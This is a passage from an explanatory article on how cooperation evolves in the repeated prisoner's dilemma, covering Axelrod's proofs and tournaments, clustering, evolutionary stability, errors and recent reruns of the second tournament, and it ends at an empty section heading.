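# Whether cooperation can emerge among defectors without intelligence, and what foresight and reputation change

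## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and evolution by copying success

The evolution of cooperation is the study of how individuals come to help one another when each would do better, at least in the short run, by accepting help and giving none. Biologists, economists and political scientists work on this question using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Classical game theory assumes that players reason about their own interests. Evolutionary game theory drops this assumption. Its players follow rules of behaviour, and the rules that earn more become more common whether or not anyone understands why.

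In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) argued that egoists can cooperate without any authority over them, whereas Thomas Hobbes had argued in 1651 that selfish people need a strong government to do so. According to Axelrod, they can cooperate even where nearly everyone else refuses to, so long as a few individuals who return cooperation have some dealings with each other. His argument assumes only a small game, the chance to play it again, and a process that copies successful strategies.

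### A single meeting

In the usual story, police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a shorter sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stay silent than that both confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, usually get the credit for the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker added the prisoners later to explain the idea to psychologists.

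Stripped of the story, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod's payoffs, in points to the player choosing the row, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Against a cooperator, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting earns more in either case, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

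Axelrod's definition requires that T > R > P > S and that R exceed the average of T and S. The second condition ensures that players do better by both cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other (here, 3 rather than an average of 2.5). The two players' payoffs can differ in size and even in kind. Cooperation also need not benefit anyone else. In one of Axelrod's examples, two firms cooperate by keeping their prices high at their customers' expense.

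Many mathematical papers use a simpler version, the donation game, in which a player may give up c points to give the partner a larger number, b. If both players cooperate, each gains b − c, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one cooperates, that player loses c and the other gains b. A player who cooperates instead of defecting therefore scores c less, whatever the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

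### Meeting again

According to the classical argument, repeating the game does not change the outcome if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Their choices in the round before cannot change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

The argument for defecting in every round fails when the players don't know which round will be the last. Let w be the probability, after each round, that the same two players meet for another. (Axelrod also lets w cover the tendency to value later payoffs less, which doesn't change the calculations.) The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so at w = 0.9 a pair plays ten rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate then earn an average of 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10. If one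 player always defects and the other cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, the first player earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the nine rounds expected to follow, for a total of 14. Always cooperating with the same partner would have earned 30. In general, cooperating with this partner is better when 3/(1 − w) exceeds 5 + w/(1 − w), which means when w is greater than 1/2.

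John Nash worked out most of this in a comment on Flood and Dresher's draft. He described the permanently retaliating strategy and noted that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An equilibrium, now usually called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. In the donation game, a defector facing a retaliator receives the benefit b once and nothing afterwards, while a cooperator can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w), where c is the cost of cooperating and w is the probability of another round. The cooperator's total is larger exactly when w > c/b. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) gives this as a necessary condition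 for direct reciprocity to lead to cooperation. If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance of meeting again must be greater than one in three.

Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others. The same two individuals need never meet twice, because cooperation depends on reputation, which is what an agent knows or believes about another's conduct towards third parties. Nowak's matching condition for indirect reciprocity is that the probability of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed c/b.

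### Strategies

A strategy says what to do after any possible history of play. Axelrod uses two cases to prove that no strategy is best against all partners once w is high enough. The best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect, but the best reply to a permanent retaliator, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, is to never defect.

Six strategies recur in the literature. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) writes strategies that depend only on the previous round as four probabilities of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected. The last column uses that notation.

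| Strategy | Rule | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | It defects in every round. | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always Cooperate | It cooperates in every round. | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tit for Tat | It cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | It plays like Tit for Tat but sometimes cooperates after a partner's defection. | 1, x, 1, x |
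| Win-stay lose-shift | It repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a poor one (1 or 0). | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Grim trigger | It cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good. | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Mistakes are the main reason to consider strategies other than Tit for Tat. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern. Two grim trigger players never return to cooperation after a mistake. Generous Tit for Tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a probability that Nowak puts at 1 − c/b, or two-thirds when the benefit is three times the cost. Two win-stay lose-shift players also recover, after one round of mutual defection. The accidental defector earns 5 and defects again, while the victim earns 0 and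 switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift does badly against Always Defect, because it cooperates every second round and earns nothing in those rounds.

### Two models of selection

Selection is any process in which strategies that score well become more common. Axelrod lists three ways this can happen among people: they try various strategies and keep what works, they imitate others who are doing better, or those with poor strategies lose their positions. In biology, organisms with successful strategies leave more offspring. The same equations can describe all four processes, at least roughly.

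The standard equations are the replicator dynamics, which Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call the first and most important game dynamics in the field. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If p is the share, W the strategy's payoff and W̄ the average, then for small changes

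dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄.

A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks.

In a large population of half cooperators and half defectors, players meet at random and play each opponent once. Cooperators average 1.5 points, defectors 3, and the population 2.25. The cooperators' share in the next generation is therefore 0.5 × 1.5/2.25, or one third. It falls to about 18 per cent a generation later, and then to about 6. The population's average payoff also falls, from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50. Selection lowers everyone's average payoff here because defectors outscore cooperators regardless of how well the population as a whole is doing.

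Replicator dynamics exclude random variation because they treat the population as infinite. The Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, includes it by modelling a population of fixed, finite size. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaces an individual picked at random. In a population of one defector and nine cooperators, each playing the single-meeting game once with all the others, the defector averages 5 points and each cooperator 2.67. The defector therefore has a 17 per cent chance of reproducing at the first step, against 9 per cent for any given cooperator. After that step there is about a 16 per cent chance that there are two defectors and about an 8 per cent chance that there are none. Under the replicator equation, the defectors' share would be certain to grow. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation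 with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) applied the Moran process to the repeated game, with strategies whose memory ranged from a single round to the whole history.

Pairwise comparison, which Nowak uses in the 2026 paper, is a closely related process. An individual compares its payoff with that of one randomly chosen role model, and the more the role model's payoff exceeds its own, the more likely it is to adopt the role model's strategy. In Nowak's simulations, population size and the rate at which new strategies appear can decide whether cooperation or defection prevails.

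### Stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973. Write π(x | y) for the payoff to strategy x against strategy y. The common strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ, one of two things holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

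A rare newcomer meets almost nobody but natives, so the first line is usually enough to determine whether newcomers can spread. If newcomers do exactly as well against natives as natives do against each other, the second line compares how well each does against newcomers.

Three examples with w = 0.9 illustrate the definition. Always Cooperate is not stable, because a lone defector earns 50 while the natives earn 30. Always Defect resists a lone Tit for Tat player, who loses the first round and earns 9 while the natives earn 10. Tit for Tat resists a lone Always Defect player, who earns 14 while the natives earn 30.

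Always Cooperate is harder for Tit for Tat to keep out. In a Tit for Tat population it earns 30, the same as everyone else, and the tie-break doesn't separate them either. Selection neither favours nor removes it, so its numbers can drift upwards by chance, and once it is common enough, defectors can exploit it. Tit for Tat is therefore not evolutionarily stable on the strict definition. Axelrod uses a weaker requirement, collective stability, under which no newcomer may score higher than the natives, and Tit for Tat meets it when w is large enough. Axelrod treats the two notions as equivalent for strategies that never defect first, but this example contradicts that. The difference matters in practice because cooperation in Nowak's 2026 simulations of the donation game typically breaks down through this drift towards leniency.

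### Starting, thriving and lasting

Axelrod separates three questions about cooperation. The first is how it gets started where almost everyone defects. A single Tit for Tat player cannot start it, because it scores 9 where the defectors score 10, but a cluster, a small group whose members meet each other more often than they would by chance, sometimes can. The second is how a cooperative strategy fares among a mix of strategies, which Axelrod studied with computer tournaments. The third is whether cooperation lasts once it is common.

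In Nowak's 2006 summary, Tit for Tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, but win-stay lose-shift is better at maintaining it. Always Defect also lasts very well, but it leaves everyone with a third of what they could have earned by cooperating.

### What "without intelligence" means

The claim that cooperation can evolve without intelligence means that no agent has to plan, want or understand it. Retaliation can be a fixed response, and no one has to estimate the continuation probability. Foresight is the capacity to choose a move by its expected effect on later rounds. A player with foresight cooperates because it expects those rounds to come, but a player can also follow a cooperative rule without foresight, because past players who used the rule earned the payoffs of later rounds.

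The phrase "without intelligence" fits genetic inheritance better than imitation. A trader who copies a more profitable rival has to notice the rival's profits, even if he doesn't know what causes them.

A reciprocator must be able to direct its response at the right partner. Axelrod lists recognition and recall as requirements, but shows that very little of either may be enough. A bacterium that interacts with only one other organism does not need to tell partners apart, and a strategy like Tit for Tat needs to remember only one move. Staying in one place, or in constant contact with a partner as a hermit crab does with its sea anemone, substitutes for recognition.

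Intelligence does add something. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, in a 1981 paper that Axelrod revised as a chapter of the book, named four improvements that primates enjoy:

- a more complex memory;
- more complex processing of the history in choosing the next move;
- a better estimate of the chance of meeting the same individual again;
- a better ability to distinguish between individuals.

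They thought discrimination might be among the most important, since it lets an agent deal with many others without treating them all alike. Another ability on the list, estimating w, can work against cooperation, because an agent that is good at it can tell when a partner is sick or about to leave, and can defect while there is still something to gain.

All four abilities concern how two partners treat each other. An agent might also observe how its partner treats third parties, but Axelrod's basic model excludes this by letting players know only the history of their own interaction. Nowak points out that indirect reciprocity, which depends on such information, requires keeping track of a whole group's changing relations, and that people rely on language and gossip to do it. An agent with this ability can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat at their first meeting, whereas Tit for Tat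 would have to lose a round to find out.

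## Proofs: when cooperators can invade a population of defectors

A lone Tit for Tat player loses a point in its first round with each defector and never recovers it, however long the relationship lasts. A cleverer newcomer could not outscore the defectors either. They defect whatever it does, so it loses a point each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. Always Defect is therefore collectively stable at every value of w, as Axelrod proves.

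### A cluster of reciprocators

That proof covers newcomers who arrive one at a time. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, showed that a group can succeed where each member alone would fail. Let p be the fraction of a newcomer's meetings that are with other newcomers. At w = 0.9 a Tit for Tat newcomer earns 30 from another newcomer and 9 from a native, so it averages 30p + 9(1 − p). The natives are so numerous that they hardly ever meet a newcomer, and they average 10. The newcomers do better when

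30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which simplifies to 21p > 1, or p > 1/21. Five per cent of meetings is enough.

This fraction is the share of the newcomers' meetings that are with each other, not their share of the population. If everyone mixed at random, 20 newcomers among 10,000 players would have about one in 500 of their meetings with each other. They need to meet about 25 times as often as that, so something has to keep them together. Axelrod imagines a business school class whose graduates join different firms but still deal with one another. He also suggests that trading favours in the early US Congress may have begun in the boardinghouses where small groups of legislators lived.

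For any w, the same calculation gives p > (1 − w)/(3 − w). At w = 0.5, more than a fifth of the newcomers' meetings must be with each other. At w = 0.99654, where the median game lasts 200 rounds, Axelrod puts the requirement at one meeting in a thousand. This is slightly too low, since the formula gives about one in 580.

Under random mixing, how often reciprocators meet each other depends on their share of the population. Defectors also score more against them, earning 14 against a Tit for Tat player and 10 against another defector. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (Nakamaru and colleagues, 1997) gives the share of the population that Tit for Tat needs to invade under these conditions as (1 − w)/(3w − 1).

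| w | Average rounds | Share of meetings a cluster must exceed | Share of a randomly mixing population it must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | No share is enough |
| 2/3 | 3 | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.99654 | 289 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

Once a cluster of reciprocators is established, its growth benefits them more than it benefits the defectors. At w = 0.9, a Tit for Tat player scores 21 points more against another Tit for Tat player than against a defector, while a defector scores only 4 points more against a Tit for Tat player than against another defector.

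No strategy can invade with a smaller cluster than Tit for Tat needs. Always Cooperate also earns 30 with its own kind but nothing from defectors, so it can invade only if more than a third of its meetings are with fellow cooperators. Win-stay lose-shift tries cooperation again every second round, so it earns 4.7 from a defector and needs about 21 per cent. Axelrod proves that the requirement is lowest for strategies he calls maximally discriminating, such as Tit for Tat. Such a strategy eventually cooperates even with a partner who has never cooperated, because two newcomers who each waited for the other would never begin. After that, it never cooperates with Always Defect again and always cooperates with its own kind.

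### How neighbours supply the clusters

Clusters form on their own if offspring stay near their parents, or if people copy those who live nearby. Nakamaru and colleagues simulated this with 500 players on a ring, each randomly assigned Tit for Tat or Always Defect. Each player played the repeated game with its two neighbours. Players with lower total scores tended to die sooner, and each one that died was replaced by a copy of one of its neighbours.

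Long runs of the same strategy soon appeared. Always Defect took over when w was below 0.6, and Tit for Tat took over when w was above 0.6, whether it started with a tenth of the places or nine-tenths. Where a run of Tit for Tat players meets a run of defectors, the two players at the border each have one neighbour of each kind. The Tit for Tat player scores 3/(1 − w) + w/(1 − w), and the defector scores 5 + w/(1 − w) + 1/(1 − w). These totals are equal at w = 0.6, which explains the threshold. At w = 0.9 they are 39 and 24, so the defector is likely to die first and the border tends to move into the defectors' territory, however many defectors there are elsewhere on the ring.

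Living among neighbours can also hurt cooperators. In a large, randomly mixing population, Tit for Tat can keep out Always Defect at any w above 0.5 once it is common, but on the ring it loses when w is between 0.5 and 0.6. Nakamaru and colleagues attribute this kind of disadvantage to spite. A defector that exploits its neighbour hastens the neighbour's death, and a copy of the defector may then fill the empty site. On a two-dimensional grid, where each player had eight neighbours, the results fell between those for the ring and random mixing.

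In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Brembs (1996) describes a simpler grid, on which each square goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours. A block of four unconditional cooperators can gain a foothold there even if players meet only once and remember nothing, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and eight neighbours to a square, each cooperator in the block would score 9 and a defector beside it 16. If the four play Tit for Tat instead, at w = 0.9, they score 135 each and the defector 88, so the block grows. A lone Tit for Tat player would score 72, against 84 for the defectors around it, and disappear.

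### Chance in a finite population

In an infinite population, a strategy that scores below average can only decline, but in a finite one it may spread by chance. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) calculated the probability that a single Tit for Tat player's descendants would take over a population of defectors under the Moran process.

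If strategy didn't affect reproduction, one individual's descendants would eventually make up the whole population, and each of the N individuals would have a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. When a Tit for Tat player's chance is greater than 1/N, selection favours its takeover overall, even though selection works against it at first. By chance, its descendants can become numerous enough early on to outscore the defectors. In a population of 100 with w = 0.9, this takes eight Tit for Tat players.

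The one-third rule applies when the population is large and selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. Under this rule, selection favours a takeover by Tit for Tat if it would outscore Always Defect in a population that is one-third Tit for Tat and two-thirds Always Defect.

The fraction comes from the formula for the chance that Tit for Tat takes over. When selection is weak, the formula weights the payoff difference at the stage with i Tit for Tat players in proportion to N − i, so the early stages matter most. The difference is linear in i, so only the weighted average of i matters, and in a large population that average is N/3.

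Let n be the average number of rounds that a pair plays. A Tit for Tat player then earns 3n from its own kind and n − 1 from a defector, while a defector earns n + 4 from a Tit for Tat player and n from another defector. With one-third Tit for Tat and two-thirds defectors, Tit for Tat comes out ahead when

3n + 2(n − 1) > (n + 4) + 2n,

which gives n > 3. Pairs must therefore play more than three rounds on average. Small populations need more, because a player who helps a partner is helping a large part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues find that a population of four needs more than 6.75 rounds and a population of three more than 10.5. With only two individuals, no number of rounds is enough.

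Given these results, they propose a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. A lone newcomer must be at a disadvantage, and its chance of taking over must be less than 1/N. In a large population under weak selection, with more than three rounds, Always Defect meets the first requirement but not the second.

The advantage can be slight, though. In one example in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single Tit for Tat mutant has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. Chance can start cooperation without a cluster, but probably only where reciprocators keep appearing over a long time, since nearly 99 in 100 such mutants would die out.

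Cooperators again struggle to take over when the population is very large. For any fixed strength of selection, their chance of takeover approaches zero as the population grows, because their early disadvantage becomes too hard to overcome by luck. Nowak and colleagues conclude that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation. The limits also have to be taken with care because, according to *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, the relation between population size and the strength of selection can create or erase such effects.

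### Keeping defectors out

Suppose that nearly everyone now plays Tit for Tat and earns 3/(1 − w). A newcomer's partner is always about to either cooperate or defect, and nothing else about the past matters, so the newcomer's best reply to each is always the same. If the newcomer defects at all, there are therefore only two patterns to check. It can always defect, or it can repeatedly defect once and then cooperate once to win the partner back.

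Constant defection earns the same against Tit for Tat as against permanent retaliators, so it does no better than the natives when w is at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for a total of 5/(1 − w²), which is no better than the natives' score when w is at least 2/3. Tit for Tat therefore resists any lone newcomer when w is at least 2/3. At w = 0.6, for example, the natives earn 7.5 and a constant defector earns 6.5, but an alternator earns 7.8.

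Forgiveness is what raises the requirement. A population of permanent retaliators is safe from w = 1/2, because an exploiter cannot win back their cooperation after the first defection. (A w of 2/3 means three rounds on average, the same number as in the one-third rule, but this is a coincidence of the payoffs.)

Axelrod calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. He proves that a nice strategy can be collectively stable only if it has some chance of retaliating after the other player's first defection. Otherwise a newcomer could defect on a move that brings no retaliation.

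If no single newcomer can invade a population playing a nice strategy, no cluster can either. The natives earn 3 points a round from each other. A cluster member's average combines what it earns from its own kind with what it earns from the natives. It cannot average more than 3 with its own kind, because R exceeds the average of T and S, and it cannot average more than 3 with the natives, or it could have invaded alone. Its overall average therefore cannot exceed 3. Always Defect lacks this protection because defectors earn only 1 point a round from each other, so a cluster can do better.

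### Neutral newcomers

Axelrod's proofs rule out newcomers who score more than the natives, but establish little about newcomers who score the same. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed how much this matters in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. They proved that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, can be evolutionarily stable when w is large enough. Brembs reports the condition as w > 1/3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that use chance.

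Brembs illustrates the argument with two variants of Tit for Tat. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its partner. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats always cooperate with each other, so they score the same until a third strategy enters the population.

Suppose mutation keeps producing a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players, with w = 0.9. Tit for Tat alternates defections with them and earns 23.7. Tit for Two Tats ignores the first defection, cooperates from then on and earns 27, so it becomes more common relative to Tit for Tat. As it spreads, Suspicious Tit for Tat gains an advantage, because it earns 32 against Tit for Two Tats, while Tit for Two Tats players earn 30 against each other.

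Always Cooperate can also spread by drift among Tit for Tat players, and defectors can invade once it is common enough. At w = 0.9, a lone defector earns 14 from each Tit for Tat player and 50 from each Always Cooperate player, while the existing players earn 30 from each other. The defector therefore does better than they do if Always Cooperate players make up more than four-ninths of the population.

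The same thing can happen to defectors. Among them, Suspicious Tit for Tat never meets any cooperation to copy, so it defects in every round and earns 10, as they do. If its share drifts above about 7 per cent, a lone Tit for Tat player will outscore the rest of the population, because it earns 23.7 from each suspicious partner. That player can then start cooperation without a cluster, which it could not do among pure defectors.

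García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. When the game is likely to last long enough and nothing restricts the strategies that can appear, every equilibrium has a way out of this kind, including equilibria among very sophisticated strategies. They infer that more cognition would do little to stop populations moving between cooperation and defection, and that the supply of new strategies matters more. (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, observed such movements in a model with only three strategies.)

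A modeller's choice of strategies can therefore affect a model's result. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object to the common set of Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect because two of the three are cooperative. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but noticeably less of it.

Boyd and Lorberbaum thought their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. The thresholds for clusters and for resisting higher-scoring newcomers still hold, because they don't depend on strict evolutionary stability. But these thresholds are not enough to prove that cooperation will last indefinitely once it is common.

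### Errors

Tit for Tat is also vulnerable to action errors, in which a player makes a move other than the one intended. When these errors are rare, two Tit for Tat players can be in one of three patterns: both cooperate, they take turns defecting, or both defect. While both cooperate, an error by either player starts the alternation. An error during the alternation is equally likely to leave both defecting, if the player due to cooperate slips, or both cooperating, if the player due to defect slips. While both defect, an error by either player restarts the alternation.

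Either player's error ends mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but the alternation has one exit to each. In the long run the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. The average payoff is

(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25

points a round, instead of 3. Making errors rarer does not change this average, only the time it takes to reach it. Short relationships mostly escape: at w = 0.9, with one error in every hundred moves, about five pairs in six finish without any error at all.

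In long relationships, errors cause selection to favour leniency, which would otherwise spread only by drift. An unconditional cooperator among Tit for Tat players recovers quickly from its own mistakes and its partner's, so its average payoff is close to 3, while the Tit for Tat players average 2.25. This is why Always Cooperate can easily invade Tit for Tat in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, after which defectors invade.

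Errors can nevertheless make some strategies evolutionarily stable, because they reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise behave alike. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that, with errors, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves. Tit for Tat does not meet this condition when w is above 2/3. If a Tit for Tat partner defects by accident, a player who retaliates starts a cycle of alternating defections and earns 26.3 points at w = 0.9, while a player who keeps cooperating earns 30.

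Always Defect is a best reply to itself at any w, since nothing a player does can change an unconditional defector's next move. Errors also make it harder for Suspicious Tit for Tat to drift in among defectors, because it loses a point whenever it cooperates in response to a defector's accidental cooperation. A cluster of Tit for Tat players can still invade, because even 2.25 points a round from each other is more than twice what defectors earn among themselves.

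## Computer tournaments and simulated evolution

In the proofs, two or three known strategies play against each other. A reciprocator among people or animals would meet a much greater variety of strategies, and what works best against one partner can do badly against another. To study such mixtures, Axelrod invited people in the late 1970s to write computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had every program play every other.

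### Axelrod's two tournaments

Fourteen game theorists from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology entered the first tournament. Each program played games of 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against Random, a program that cooperated half the time. Two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 points each per game, and two that always defected would have scored 200 each. Tit for Tat, the simplest program in the tournament, won with an average of 504 points per game. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had entered it.

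The top eight programs were all nice, meaning that they never defected first (Axelrod overlooked defections in the last couple of rounds). Their average scores ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. This is partly because nice programs scored about 600 with each other, and with eight of them in the tournament, each played more than half its games against a nice partner.

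How the nice programs ranked among themselves depended largely on how they did against two of the other programs. The more important was Downing, which looked ahead by estimating how likely its partner was to cooperate after it had cooperated and after it had defected. It then made the choices it expected to give the best long-term score. But it began by assuming that its partner's behaviour didn't depend on its own, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many programs punished it for this, and it finished tenth. According to Axelrod, Downing would have won by a large margin if it had started from the opposite assumption, so its poor result was due more to a pessimistic guess about the other players than to foresight.

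Another program, Joss, played Tit for Tat but defected a tenth of the time after its partner had cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, Joss defected this way in round 6, and the two then took turns defecting. After Joss did so again in round 25, both defected for the rest of the game. Joss won by 241 points to 236, in a game where each could have scored 600. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner in a single game, because it never defects more often than its partner. It won the tournament by getting good results for both itself and its partners.

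Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving program than the winner, would have come first if anyone had submitted it. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample. Among the nice programs, the least forgiving, a grim trigger, scored lowest.

Axelrod circulated these findings and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and added Random again. To stop programs from exploiting a known last round, he gave each round a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last. In practice he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. All the entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before, and anyone was allowed to submit it, but only Rapoport did. It won again.

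Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that their programs should be forgiving, and others that they could exploit forgiving programs. One of the exploitative programs, Tester, defected in the first round to test its partner's response. If the partner retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played Tit for Tat. If not, it soon settled into defecting every second round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliates against this pattern, so Tester would average 4 points a round against it and leave it with 1.5. The biologist John Maynard Smith had entered Tit for Two Tats, and it came 24th. Tester came only 46th, because it lost more points against programs that retaliated than it gained from the others. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not.

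Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four traits:

- It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary conflict.
- It retaliates at once, so a partner has little reason to keep defecting.
- It forgives after one retaliation, which allows cooperation to resume.
- It is clear, so a partner can work out that exploiting it won't pay.

Unlike the other three, clarity helps only if a partner, or the partner's programmer, can recognise the strategy and adapt to it.

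### The ecological run

A program can do well in a single tournament by exploiting weak opponents. To find out how long such success would last, Axelrod simulated a series of further tournaments. All the strategies began with equal shares of a population. Each strategy's share then grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mix of strategies, as in the replicator dynamics.

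The eleven lowest-ranked entries lost half their numbers within five generations. By the fiftieth generation the bottom third had almost vanished. Harrington, the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations alongside Tit for Tat. It then began to decline, as the programs it exploited were dying out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit for Tat held the largest share throughout and was still growing faster than any other strategy when the run ended.

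Axelrod called this simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because it changed the proportions of existing strategies without introducing new ones. Its outcome therefore depended heavily on the starting mixture. Of the 63 strategies, 39 were nice, so about 62 per cent of the initial population never defected first. At this continuation probability, a cluster of Tit for Tat players needs less than 0.2 per cent of its meetings to be between its own members to invade a population of defectors, and the simulation started far above that threshold.

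### Rerunning the second tournament

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, tested how far the tournament's result depended on luck and on the other entries. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the programs submitted to the second survives, and the team got it running on modern computers without changing the programs' rules. Axelrod had published only four of the five game lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), and the team worked out from the average that the fifth must have been 156. Because some programs make random choices, the team ran the whole tournament 25,000 times.

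Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31 per cent. They averaged 2.88 and 2.86 points a round, and with different random numbers Borufsen might have won in 1980. His program mostly plays like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and of alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

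Most other programs finished within a few places of their original rank. Among the top programs, Champion moved the most, falling from second to twelfth. The researchers found and corrected a programming error in it, but could not tell whether the error had affected the original tournament.

On average, programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and only those in about the bottom seventh of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues point out that entrants already knew about Tit for Tat's first victory, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

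In the original tournament, every move was carried out as programmed. When the researchers reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent and Tit for Tat dropped out of the top ten. Its retaliation prolongs accidental conflicts, as expected from the calculation for two Tit for Tat players with errors. Borufsen's program came tenth. The winner cooperated in 61 per cent of its moves and Tit for Tat in 70 per cent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have allowed for errors if the rules had included them.

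The team also had 209 newer strategies from an open-source library. They first added these to the original field in every possible combination of one, two, three or four, which made more than 78 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won about 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. In a blog post with the same title as the paper (2025), Knight argues that the original field suited Tit for Tat so well that a few newcomers made little difference, and that it is a mistake to generalise from that field.

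The results with all 272 strategies support Knight. Average cooperation fell to 63 per cent, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it were produced by automated training, in which a computer repeatedly varies a strategy and keeps the versions that score well. They cooperated with each other and exploited weaker players. They also had an advantage because they had trained against many of the strategies in the library. Even so, their success weakens Axelrod's advice to players not to be envious or too clever. Knight and colleagues say it is good to be a little envious, acceptable to be clever and important to adapt to how cooperative the others are.

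Some of the 1980 programs ranked higher as errors became more common. In the field of 272, the best of them came fifth when 1 per cent of moves went wrong and third when 5 per cent did. Their extra rules had helped little in a tournament where most partners cooperated reliably.

People wrote all the programs in the original tournaments to do well against other people's programs, and no tournament began with a population of defectors. The tournaments therefore bear on the second of Axelrod's three questions, how a reciprocal strategy fares in a mixed field. It does well, though which version does best depends on the field. The tournaments cannot show how reciprocity would arise without a designer, because that requires strategies produced by a blind process.

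### Evolution from a random start

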